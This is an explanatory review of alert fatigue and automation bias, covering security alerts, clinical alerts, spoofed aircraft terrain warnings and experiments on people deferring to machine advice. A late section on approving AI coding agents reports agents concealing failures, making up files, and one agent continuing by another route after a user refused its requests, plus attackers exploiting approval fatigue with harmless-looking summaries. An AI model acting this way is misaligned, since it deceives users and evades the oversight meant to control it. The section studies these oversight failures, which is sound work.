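*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) distinguishes between harmless alerts that analysts label as malicious and alerts they never decide on. The distinction is useful because training analysts to judge alerts better does little for alerts nobody opens. To explain the underlying problem, the survey cites the computer scientist Stefan Axelsson, who showed that even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when real intrusions are rare.

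Analysts can also narrow a detection rule so that it stops alerting them to familiar, harmless activity. *The Exclusion Ratchet* describes how these exclusions accumulate and persist. They reduce false alarms and save time every day, but if an attacker later behaves like the excluded activity, that rule won't alert the analysts.

Hospital software warns clinicians about drug interactions and doses. In the studies cited by *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of these alerts. The paper uses the override rates as a rough substitute for false alarm rates, to compare with its own system, in which 25% of the weakest alerts and 66% of the strongest were true. This comparison assumes that clinicians were right whenever they overrode an alert, but the paper also notes that frequent poor alerts may lead them to override important ones. Staff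 who override 90% of alerts find most of them unhelpful or have no time for them, but the override rate doesn't measure how many of the dismissed warnings were correct.

### False terrain warnings

The false alarms in these examples came from imperfect detectors, unusual but harmless events or linked faults, but people can also cause them on purpose. Airliners carry a terrain awareness and warning system, which compares the aircraft's position and path with a stored map of the ground and sounds a "PULL UP" warning if a collision seems likely. Many aircraft get that position from satellite navigation signals, which someone on the ground can block (jamming) or replace with counterfeits (spoofing). If the signal is spoofed, the aircraft's computers may calculate a false position or height and warn of terrain that isn't there.

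EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin from the European Union's aviation safety agency, describes false "PULL UP" warnings during cruise, descent, approach and landing. Crews have no specific cockpit indication of whether the signal is being jammed or spoofed. Jamming is usually obvious because equipment stops receiving the signal, but spoofing is harder to notice. According to EASA, the symptoms of spoofing include navigation displays that disagree about the aircraft's position, clocks that jump, and an abnormal difference between ground speed and airspeed. Some effects can last after the aircraft leaves the affected area, so a false warning may come later, during the approach.

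EASA reported in 2024 that some pilots had obeyed these warnings by climbing rapidly without coordinating with air traffic control, and the 2026 bulletin describes the same response. Such a climb can take the aircraft towards others flying above it. The cockpit systems also give "PULL UP" warnings priority over traffic warnings, so the crew may be less likely to hear about the danger.

EASA listed 49 flight information regions, the areas into which authorities divide airspace, as the main ones affected by interference in the 30 days to 25 November 2026. They included Ankara, Warsaw, Delhi and Yangon.

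The chance that a terrain warning is true (its PPV) now depends on where the crew is flying. Far from any interference, a "PULL UP" may be well worth obeying at once. In a spoofed area, most such warnings could be false, but obeying may still be right because flying into a mountain is so much worse than climbing unnecessarily. The experiments on false alarms suggest that crews who hear many false warnings may become slower to respond to a real one.

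How well a crew can check a terrain warning depends on the phase of flight. An aircraft cruising at 11,000 metres is above every mountain on Earth, and its pressure altimeter doesn't need satellites, so the crew has good independent evidence that the warning is false. During a night approach among hills, the same warning might be true, and the crew may have only seconds to decide.

EASA recommends that, before crews reach an affected area, airlines train pilots to recognise interference, assess how it affects the terrain warning system, and plan routes with navigation methods that don't use satellites. In flight, crews should compare their position with ground-based navigation aids where possible, compare satellite time with other clocks, and listen closely to air traffic control. If they suspect spoofing, EASA tells them to follow the manufacturer's instructions for their type of aircraft,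 because the effects depend on how its systems are connected.

These recommendations aren't mandatory. In July 2026, EASA did not consider the problem an unsafe condition that justified a binding directive, though it left open issuing one later. It asks airlines to report every case of spoofing, including false terrain warnings, but they no longer have to report jamming that had no effect on safety. There were so many of those jamming reports that processing them burdened airlines and authorities, and most added little new information.

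## Why do people accept machine output that is wrong?

A crew that hears a false terrain warning on a dark approach may have to obey it because there is no time to check. But people also show automation bias, accepting wrong machine output even when they have plenty of time and the evidence against it is in front of them.

The idea grew out of research on airliner cockpits by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka in the 1990s. In one simulator experiment, pilots received a false message that an engine was on fire while the other instruments showed nothing wrong. They shut the engine down anyway, and many later remembered further signs of fire that had never appeared. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in medicine, recounts Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information or think carefully about the information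 they have.

### Three explanations

Suppose a radar classifier labels an airliner as a threat. The aircraft is climbing steadily and broadcasting a civilian identification code. Both suggest the label is wrong, but the operator reports an attack.

The operator may have been busy with something else, such as answering the radio, and never looked at the code. Or they may have had time to look, but relied on the label because that was easier than working out the answer. In *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, a review of 35 studies, Romeo and Conti (2025) connect this shortcut with the "cognitive miser" hypothesis, which holds that people avoid mental effort where they can.

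The operator may also have looked at all the evidence but interpreted it in light of the label, so that a steady climb looked like an aircraft gaining height for an attack. This is a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and interpret information in ways that fit existing beliefs.

All three lead to the same wrong report, but they predict different behaviour and call for different remedies.

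| Explanation | Does the operator examine the contrary evidence? | How would they describe it if asked? | What should reduce the error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention elsewhere | No | They couldn't | Removing the other task |
| Label used as a shortcut | Often not, even with time to spare | Accurately, once they looked | A stronger reason to check |
| Evidence reinterpreted | Yes | In a way that fits the label | Judging the evidence before seeing the label |

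Eye tracking can show whether the operator looked at the code, but people can look at something without taking it in. Asking operators to rate the evidence itself, such as how suspicious the climb looks, with and without the label would be a better test for reinterpretation. If the ratings change, the label has affected how they see the evidence as well as what they decide. The pilots' false memories of an engine fire suggest that this happens, although the pilots might have formed them afterwards, while explaining to themselves why they had shut down the engine.

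### When advice overturns a correct judgement

The cleanest way to measure automation bias is to record a person's own judgement, show them the machine's advice and then ask for a final answer. Researchers count how often people abandon a correct first judgement after seeing wrong advice. This excludes cases where the person had already made the same mistake alone.

In reviews of medical decision aids, clinicians abandoned a correct judgement after wrong advice in 6% to 11% of cases. This rate depends heavily on how often the aid was wrong. Suppose a clinician reads 100 X-rays with an aid that is wrong on 20 of them. The clinician first judges 15 of those 20 correctly, then gives up the right answer on 8. That is 8% of all 100 cases, but 53% of the 15 in which wrong advice could have overturned a correct judgement.

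Studies that count only the cases with wrong advice therefore tend to report higher figures. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* cites research in which experienced physicians failed to overrule wrong advice about mammograms in 33% to 48% of cases, though some of them might have misread those mammograms without the advice. *Black Box Warning* cites another study, in which clinicians accepted a computer's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the mistake led to unnecessary drugs.

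Recording a first judgement also forces people to look at the evidence, which largely removes errors that come from not looking. The method may therefore understate automation bias in ordinary work. It could also overstate the bias, because people sometimes change their minds on a second look without any advice. A control group that judges each case twice without the machine would show how often that happens. Researchers should also count the wrong judgements that people correct after seeing the machine's advice, since an aid that leads to 8 new errors and 20 corrections is still useful.

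*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that found some of the largest effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
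|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. Correct suggestions probably raised the figures in the middle column, so the gap overstates how many correct judgements the wrong suggestions overturned. Wrong suggestions were much more common than they would be with a good commercial product, and the radiologists were new to the system.

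### Does automation bias need a second task?

Much of the early research on automation complacency, the failure to monitor a machine closely enough, involved people doing several tasks at once. One explanation is that people neglect the machine because other work competes for their attention, so complacency should largely disappear when they have only one task.

However, a 2017 review cited by Romeo and Conti found automation bias in single tasks too, and linked it to mental load in general, especially how hard it is to check the machine's answer. Part of the dispute is about terminology. Some researchers think complacency and automation bias have different causes, while others think they overlap too much to be worth separating. Romeo and Conti use the terms interchangeably.

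The mammogram results suggest that people can accept wrong machine output even without a second task, because the radiologists had only one job. Extra work can still make the problem worse, as it did in the alarm experiments by Manzey and colleagues. Removing an operator's side tasks should therefore reduce errors from neglect, but not eliminate shortcuts or reinterpretation.

### An AI that got steadily worse

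In most of these experiments the machine's reliability stays the same. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, examined what happens when it declines. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with advice from what they believed was an AI system. The researchers told them it had been 96% accurate in tests.

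The researchers had edited the advice so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that, and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as another clue that something had gone wrong.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. The advice in the last block was always wrong, so the 42% of answers that were incorrect were the ones where participants followed it. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) volunteered that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes, 18 (37.5%) reported noticing the decline.

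Half of the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the advice. Schlicker and colleagues expected this to protect them, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. In the last block, the people who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Each group had only 24 people and their scores varied widely, so judging first may not do harm.

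From the second block on, the advice also made people less accurate when they had already formed an answer. This group's first judgements, made without advice, were about as accurate at the end as at the beginning, but their final answers were less accurate than their first ones.

Inattention alone does not easily explain why participants accepted wrong advice, since they had one task and could replay each sound as often as they liked. They made their first judgement before seeing the AI's advice, so the advice can't have distorted that judgement, although it might have changed what they heard on a second listen. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. Participants' confidence in their own first judgements fell sooner than their trust in the AI, even though those judgements hadn't become less accurate. The researchers consider this explanation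 tentative because they had not designed the experiment to test it.

Deferring to the AI was sensible at first, but it was a mistake to keep deferring after the AI became less accurate. Suppose, for illustration, that a participant is right 75% of the time alone, and that the AI's mistakes are unrelated to theirs. If the AI is right 96% of the time, it will be right in eight out of nine disagreements. If its accuracy drops to 50%, the participant will be right in three out of four disagreements.

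One clue to that change was how often participants disagreed with the AI. With the same invented figure of 75%, a participant would disagree with it on about three of the first ten recordings and on seven or eight of the last ten. People who had just written down their own answers were well placed to notice the increase, but it would look much the same if their own answers were getting worse instead of the machine's. Participants apparently never learned the right answers, which would have shown them whose answers were getting worse.

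The decline was also unusually fast, with only ten recordings at each level of reliability. In a hospital, a fault might be subtler or come and go, and a busy doctor might have less chance to spot it. But a hospital can compare the AI's output with later diagnoses over thousands of patients, which no single doctor can do. Schlicker and colleagues recommend that hospitals and developers share the job of looking for such faults.

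### Physicians with a language model

Unlike a heart-sound classifier, which gives one word, a language model can give a fluent argument for a wrong diagnosis. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this in Pakistan in 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

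| | Error-free recommendations | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Correct leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the difference in reasoning scores was 14 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from 8 to 20. That average includes three cases for which both groups had sound advice. If both groups scored the same on those three, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on each case they affected. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the physicians chose to consult ChatGPT, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation may have been larger.

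The trial is good evidence that training doesn't make physicians immune to wrong advice. But it had no group working without ChatGPT, so part of the difference may come from physicians losing good advice on three cases rather than being misled. It also can't show whether fluent language made the errors more persuasive than a bare diagnosis would have been. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 physicians and a newer model, scores were 7.6 points higher when each recommendation came with a rating of its likely accuracy, so the harm depends partly on how the advice is presented.

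### Rejecting good advice

Physicians also ignore language models that are right. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some physicians access to GPT-4 along with their usual resources. These physicians scored 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access to GPT-4 mostly didn't benefit from the better answers available to them. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that a later trial found a modest improvement. The result may therefore depend on the task.

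In the heart-sound experiment, the same people made both errors. In the first block, the AI was right 90% of the time, but participants using it were right only 81% of the time, so they must have rejected some correct advice. Later they accepted a good deal of wrong advice.

A single habit can lead people both to reject correct answers and to accept wrong ones. Suppose the participant who is right 75% of the time works with an AI that is right 90% of the time, and sides with it in half of their disagreements because they can't tell when it is wrong. Over 100 recordings, they will disagree on 30. In those 30, the participant will reject about 11 correct answers from the AI and accept about 4 wrong ones. They will get 82.5% right overall, which is better than working alone but worse than copying the AI. Telling this person to trust the machine less would prevent some of the 4 errors but add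 to the 11, so they need a way to tell the AI's correct answers from its wrong ones.

### Does it matter that the advice came from a machine?

People also follow wrong advice from other people, so some of what looks like automation bias may be a general tendency to stay close to any suggested answer. An experiment has to give identical advice, labelled as coming from either a person or a machine, to separate the two.

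In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), 1,339 teachers in Greece each saw a piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. A randomly assigned label attributed the mark to either a human colleague or an AI system. The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was lenient. A list next to the work showed which of the five answers were correct, and the teachers then gave their own mark.

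| Suggested mark | Average distance from the fair mark, "human" label | Average distance, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| Too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

Teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they believed it came from an AI. Adjusted for differences between teachers and regions, the remaining error was 0.3 points (22%) larger with the AI label. The label made no statistically significant difference for the lenient mark. So the teachers did not clearly correct a machine more than a person in either case, even though on average they were slightly unwilling to let AI grade students.

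The label mattered less than the suggestion itself. Even when the suggestion was labelled as human, teachers removed on average only about half of a three-point error that they could find by counting correct answers. Checking took almost no effort here, which counts against the idea that people accept wrong output mainly because checking is hard. But the experiment had no group that marked the same work without a suggestion, so it cannot rule out that some teachers disagreed that the work deserved exactly 8 or 2.

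Goulas and colleagues think teachers kept the AI's harsh mark because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. The evidence for this explanation is much weaker than the evidence for the main result. Teachers rated the AI's competence and responsibility after choosing their marks, so they may have been justifying their choice. The paper also reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability higher than the AI's for both kinds of error, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation.

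Other experiments on labels have given mixed results. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) found that the source affected whether people used advice at all, but when they did use it, they moved about as far towards human advice as towards AI advice. The results were similar for dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy a skin lesion. Together, the experiments give no good reason to expect experts to be especially suspicious of a machine.

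### Approving an AI agent's actions

AI agents make accepting machine output a routine part of the job. A coding agent may ask its user for permission before each command or file change. The user is supposed to stop dangerous actions, but most requests are harmless, and each one interrupts the work.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising an AI agent wears out the user. Users have to supervise the agent while pursuing their own goals, and it produces plans, commands and results faster than anyone can read them. After many approval requests, users stop paying close attention, a problem known as approval fatigue. They also do less of the underlying work, so they gradually lose the skill they need to recognise mistakes. Mitchell and colleagues take this last point from Bainbridge's argument about industrial plants.

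Their paper argues a position and doesn't measure approvals, but Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has published some figures. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests. The more recent *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a figure of 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading. If 97% of requests were harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of them. Users did reject 39% of the plans the agent presented, but that may be because they preferred a different design, which has little to do with danger.

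A better test is to plant a request that people should refuse. Anthropic had an outside company hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

The decline fits the idea of approval fatigue, but about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which fatigue from that session can hardly explain. They may have brought a habit of clicking "approve" from earlier work, or they may not have recognised the danger. Anthropic doesn't report whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point in the session. If it didn't, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been those who clicked fastest to begin with.

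The testers may have been less careful because they worked in an artificial environment with none of their own files at risk, or more careful because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it used the results to support its decision to replace most approval requests with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Still, a refusal rate of 13.6% is so low that moderate flaws in the study wouldn't change the conclusion that approval requests are an unreliable way to stop dangerous actions.

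Some approvals fail because the request doesn't contain what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request was uninformative. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine but doesn't show the code that approval would allow to run. Even a rested, attentive user couldn't judge it without opening the script. The reports cover only cases that went wrong, so they can't show how often review fails.

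Refusing can also seem pointless. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software workers make these decisions, one interviewee had refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit they had tried to set. The study suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust. Developers may therefore be wrong to treat a long run of approvals as evidence that users want the agent to have more freedom.

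*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Perplexity, which both sell agents, named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in responses to a US government consultation. Google DeepMind's researchers expect attackers to exploit this fatigue by wearing down the approver or presenting a harmless-looking summary of a harmful action.

Other parts of the argument by Mitchell and colleagues still lack direct evidence. They warn that developers may train agents on users' approvals, so that a tired user's quick "yes" counts as a success. The agent could then learn to produce confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would make careful review even less likely. Each step is plausible, but they describe this feedback loop as potential and offer no measurements of it. Much of their evidence that people lose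 skills comes from other uses of AI, such as writing essays, and may not apply to experienced programmers who supervise agents.

### When the agent's report is wrong

Users often judge an agent's work by the agent's own account of it. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers trusted that an agent would do what its plan said, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. They also cite experiments in which agents' reports concealed failures. Some agents gave unsupported results, replaced sources they couldn't reach with others, or made up files.

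The radar operator with a false label can still see the aircraft's code and its climb on the same screen. Someone who reads only an agent's report may have no contrary evidence to overlook or reinterpret, because the agent chose what to include. Reading the report more carefully might expose a contradiction, but to find a false result that contradicts nothing else in the report, the reader has to check the files and logs or rerun the experiment.

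## What does time pressure do to reliance on machines?

Checking a machine's output takes time, so people who are short of time may use the machine differently. One prediction is that time pressure improves their results. People with time to spare often second-guess a good aid and do worse than the aid would have done alone, whereas a hurried person might simply follow it. The rival prediction is that time pressure worsens results, because a hurried person has less chance to notice when the aid is wrong.

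A radar operator who stops checking and follows every label benefits from the correct ones but is harmed by the false ones. Experiments therefore have to measure both whether people follow the aid more often and whether they are right more often. "Reliance" here broadly means following a machine's advice, whether or not that advice is an alarm.

### Early evidence that haste can help

The first prediction comes mainly from a series of experiments by Stephen Rice and several colleagues, beginning with *Automation dependency and performance gains under time pressure* (2008). In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had participants look for targets in a simulated drone task with the help of an automated aid, and varied the time available and the aid's reliability. Participants with less time depended on the aid more. This improved the joint performance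 of person and aid when the aid was highly reliable, but worsened it when the aid was unreliable.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) follows up on earlier work in which operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid alone, while hurried operators followed it and did at least as well as the aid. The follow-up varied how hard the targets were to find, and time pressure helped less when they were easy, presumably because people can find easy targets quickly by themselves and have less to gain from advice.

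Rice and colleagues suggested that time pressure might overcome people's reluctance to use good automation. Rushing staff for this purpose would make little sense in most workplaces, because an employer who wants them to accept the aid's answer every time could let the aid decide.

### Screening tasks in which haste brought no gain

*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) found no such benefit. Forty-five novices looked for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags, half of which contained a weapon. Some had 5 seconds per bag and others had 10. They briefly saw the whole image, then viewed it through a small window that they moved with the mouse, which let the researchers record how much of each bag they searched. For half of the bags, an aid first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon. The aid was right 85% of the time, and in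 every 60 bags it raised eight false alarms and missed one weapon.

Participants were right 90.4% of the time when they had 10 seconds to answer and 83.7% when they had 5. The hurried group's extra errors were mostly missed weapons, and they searched less of a bag before calling it safe. The rules may have added to the misses, since late answers counted as "safe". The aid didn't help either group. Overall, people were right 88.3% of the time without it and 86.3% with it, and the hurried group showed no sign of relying on it more.

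Rieger and colleagues offer two reasons why their result differs from Rice's. The earlier experiments used much tighter time limits, which may have forced people to depend on the aid. And in the luggage task, the aid was less accurate than the people using it, so it was sensible not to follow it too closely.

The second reason fits the unhurried group better than the hurried one. On a measure of sensitivity similar to d′, participants with 10 seconds scored 2.81, a little above the aid's 2.59, but those with 5 seconds scored only 1.96. The hurried group therefore had good reason to give the aid more weight, but apparently did not. That group had only 21 people, so the experiment could have missed a small change. Still, the result suggests that people don't automatically turn to a machine when they are rushed.

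In a later luggage study, Rieger and Manzey (2022) gave people 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect each X-ray. Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, report that time pressure lowered performance with or without an aid, and that participants agreed with many of the aid's wrong recommendations. But this description fits only one of the study's two experiments, in which the advice came before the inspection. In the other, the advice came after the inspection, and time pressure harmed people working alone but not those with an aid. Neither experiment found that time pressure improved overall performance, and person and aid together mostly did worse than the aid alone.

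In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, the same two researchers, Rieger and Manzey, then asked people to find target letters in an artificial medical image, either alone or with a highly reliable aid. Time pressure reduced the sensitivity of people working alone, but not of those with the aid. People searched less of the image when they were rushed, and also when they had the aid, so they seem to have accepted much of its advice without checking it thoroughly. Yet people and the aid together were always less sensitive than the aid alone. Participants would have matched the aid by accepting every recommendation, so they must sometimes have wrongly overruled it.

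### Why more changed answers need not mean more trust

These studies infer reliance from people's performance or from how much they search. Research on automation bias uses a more direct method, comparing people's answers before and after they see the machine's. Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) did this with 129 adults in the United States in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Each participant judged whether the two photographs in each of 78 pairs showed the same person, as a passport officer does.

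Participants saw each pair of faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, then took as long as they liked to answer. They then saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time. People without a time limit usually take five or six seconds over such a pair, so the 10-second condition put participants under little pressure.

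Across all three conditions, accuracy rose from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it. In the table, the accuracy of first answers at each time limit is calculated from the averages Hua and colleagues published. The gap is the difference between that accuracy and the system's 92.3%.

| Time to see the faces | First answers correct | Final answers correct | Share of the gap closed | Answers changed |
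|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 50% | 17.7% |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 51% | 17.0% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 49% | 14.8% |

People gained most from the system when they had the least time, and they also changed more of their answers. Hua and colleagues describe this as greater reliance, but also point out that hurried people had more opportunities to change their answers, because they made more mistakes and so disagreed with the system more often.

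Suppose someone gives way in half of all disagreements, however long they have had to look. If haste makes their own answers worse, they will disagree with an accurate system more often and so change more answers, even though they are no more willing to defer. The results look much like this. Participants closed about half of the gap at every time limit, and both the gap and the number of changed answers were about a fifth larger at 2 seconds than at 10 seconds.

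The experiment is therefore good evidence that a machine helps people more when they have had only a glimpse of what they are judging, but poor evidence that they trust it more. The kind of time pressure also matters. The photographs were gone before people saw the advice, so more time to think would not have let them check the advice against the photographs.

At every time limit, the pair still did at least 12 percentage points worse than the system alone. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with easier faces, showed a similar pattern under time pressure, but the effects were too weak to be statistically significant.

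### Do hurried people accept more of the machine's errors?

Hua and colleagues had also predicted that hurried people would accept more of the system's mistakes. They couldn't show this or rule it out, because the system made only six mistakes, two at each time limit. They had kept the number low so that the system would be about as accurate as a real one.

On those pairs, the wrong advice made people less accurate in every condition. Accuracy fell by 44% of its original value at 2 seconds, 45% at 5 seconds and 31% at 10 seconds. This looks like the predicted effect, but the differences between conditions could easily be chance, because each condition had only 258 answers, two from each of 129 people. Overall, wrong advice overturned a correct answer on about 18% of such pairs. A difference between two conditions of less than about six or seven percentage points would be hard to tell from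 chance. The experiment would probably have missed a rise from 15% to 20%, which would matter a great deal at a border.

The overall effect of the advice is clearer. Participants switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one 1,513 times, and from a right answer to the system's wrong one 138 times. With an aid this accurate, even a large increase in harmful switches would have been small compared with the number of helpful ones.

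Tatasciore and Loft's *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure* gives more direct evidence that people miss more errors when rushed. Participants chose the best uncrewed vehicle for each mission, with either 12 or 25 seconds to accept or reject automated advice. With 12 seconds, they used the advice less accurately and found the work more demanding. According to Salatino and colleagues, they also detected fewer of the automation's errors.

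Tatasciore and Loft also varied how much the display showed about the basis for the advice. More information helped people use the advice accurately, but it didn't offset the effect of time pressure, perhaps because the information itself takes time to read. Unlike the face-matching experiment, this one limited the time for the decision itself, so participants might have found an error if they had been able to look for longer.

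### How far experts move towards an estimate

Many judgements are numbers, and a person can then accept part of the advice. Researchers measure this with the weight of advice:

Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist, a doctor who examines tissue, first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, and an AI then suggests 40%. If the pathologist's final estimate is 30%, it has moved halfway towards the advice, so the weight of advice is 0.5. The measure is awkward when the pathologist goes past the advice, which gives a result above 1, or moves away from it, which gives a result below 0. It is undefined when the first estimate and the advice are identical.

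A normalised version keeps values between 0 and 1. It divides the distance the person moved by the sum of that distance and the distance between their final estimate and the advice. The two versions agree as long as the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice.

| Final estimate (first estimate 20%, advice 40%) | Weight of advice | Normalised version |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0 | 0 |
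| 30% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 40% | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 10% | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The last row shows a drawback. The pathologist has moved away from the advice, but the normalised version counts this as partial reliance.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) used the normalised version in an experiment with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with predictions from a real AI system. In both rounds, half of the images came with a 10-second countdown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the others.

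| | No countdown | 10-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Normalised reliance | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct judgements overturned by wrong advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 | 27.8 |

The AI reduced the experts' errors, perhaps more under time pressure, though that difference could be due to chance. The increase in reliance from 0.48 to 0.54 was statistically significant. An earlier paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), reports an increase from 0.49 to 0.55, but it appears to use the same 560 assessments, so it doesn't provide independent support. The experts were almost equally confident in their estimates with and without the countdown.

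Rosbach and colleagues interpret the increase as a sign that hurried experts rely on the AI to reduce mental effort. But an expert who ignored the AI completely would still score above zero if their second estimate differed from the one they had made weeks earlier. If haste makes estimates more erratic, the score will therefore tend to rise even if nobody relies on the AI more. A separate statistical model estimated how well the first estimate and the AI's prediction each accounted for the final answer, and it also gave the AI more weight under time pressure. Erratic first estimates could produce that result too, because they would be a poorer guide to what the expert later thought. A group that made both estimates without AI would show how much of the increase comes from erratic estimates.

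Rosbach and colleagues counted an estimate as an outright error if it fell on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum share of tumour cells needed for a common genetic test. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct judgement in 38 of the 560 assessments (about 7%), equally often with and without the countdown. Right advice corrected a wrong judgement only 29 times. So although the AI brought the average estimate closer to the truth, it also put slightly more estimates on the wrong side of the threshold. A hospital might care more about the threshold, because it determines which patients can have the test.

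The overturned judgements were off by 27.8 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe but not more frequent. That distinction would be important, but each condition had only 19 such cases and the errors varied widely. A rough calculation suggests that the true error could be anywhere from 4 points smaller under pressure to 21 points larger. The result justifies a larger experiment but is too weak to show that time pressure makes the errors larger.

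### When haste changes which help is best

In some experiments people see the machine's answer immediately, and in others they must answer first themselves. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, tested whether time pressure affects both arrangements equally. Participants played doctors who chose medicines for sick aliens using a set of logical rules. An AI suggested a medicine and gave a short reason. It recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It scored 70%, with half marks for inferior medicines.

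In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes. Some had no timer, while others had one clock for the whole session and another that suggested 60 seconds per patient. Overreliance in the table is the share of the AI's wrong or inferior suggestions that participants also chose.

| | Score, no timer | Score, timer | Seconds per patient, no timer | Seconds per patient, timer | Overreliance, no timer | Overreliance, timer |
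|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 | 44 | – | – |
| AI's answer first | 77% | 74% | 76 | 41 | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 | 55 | 36% | 44% |

Time pressure lowered people's scores by 15 percentage points when they worked alone, but by only about 3 when they had the AI's help. Those who saw the AI's answer first copied many more of its bad suggestions when they were rushed, but their scores barely fell. Presumably they also accepted more of its good suggestions, and their own rushed answers would have been much worse.

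Without a timer, the two kinds of help were about equally good. With a timer, people who saw the AI's answer first were 14 seconds faster per patient and scored about the same. In 20 minutes they could treat roughly 29 patients instead of 22. Whether that is worth the extra overreliance depends on how much harm a bad prescription does and what happens to patients who have to wait.

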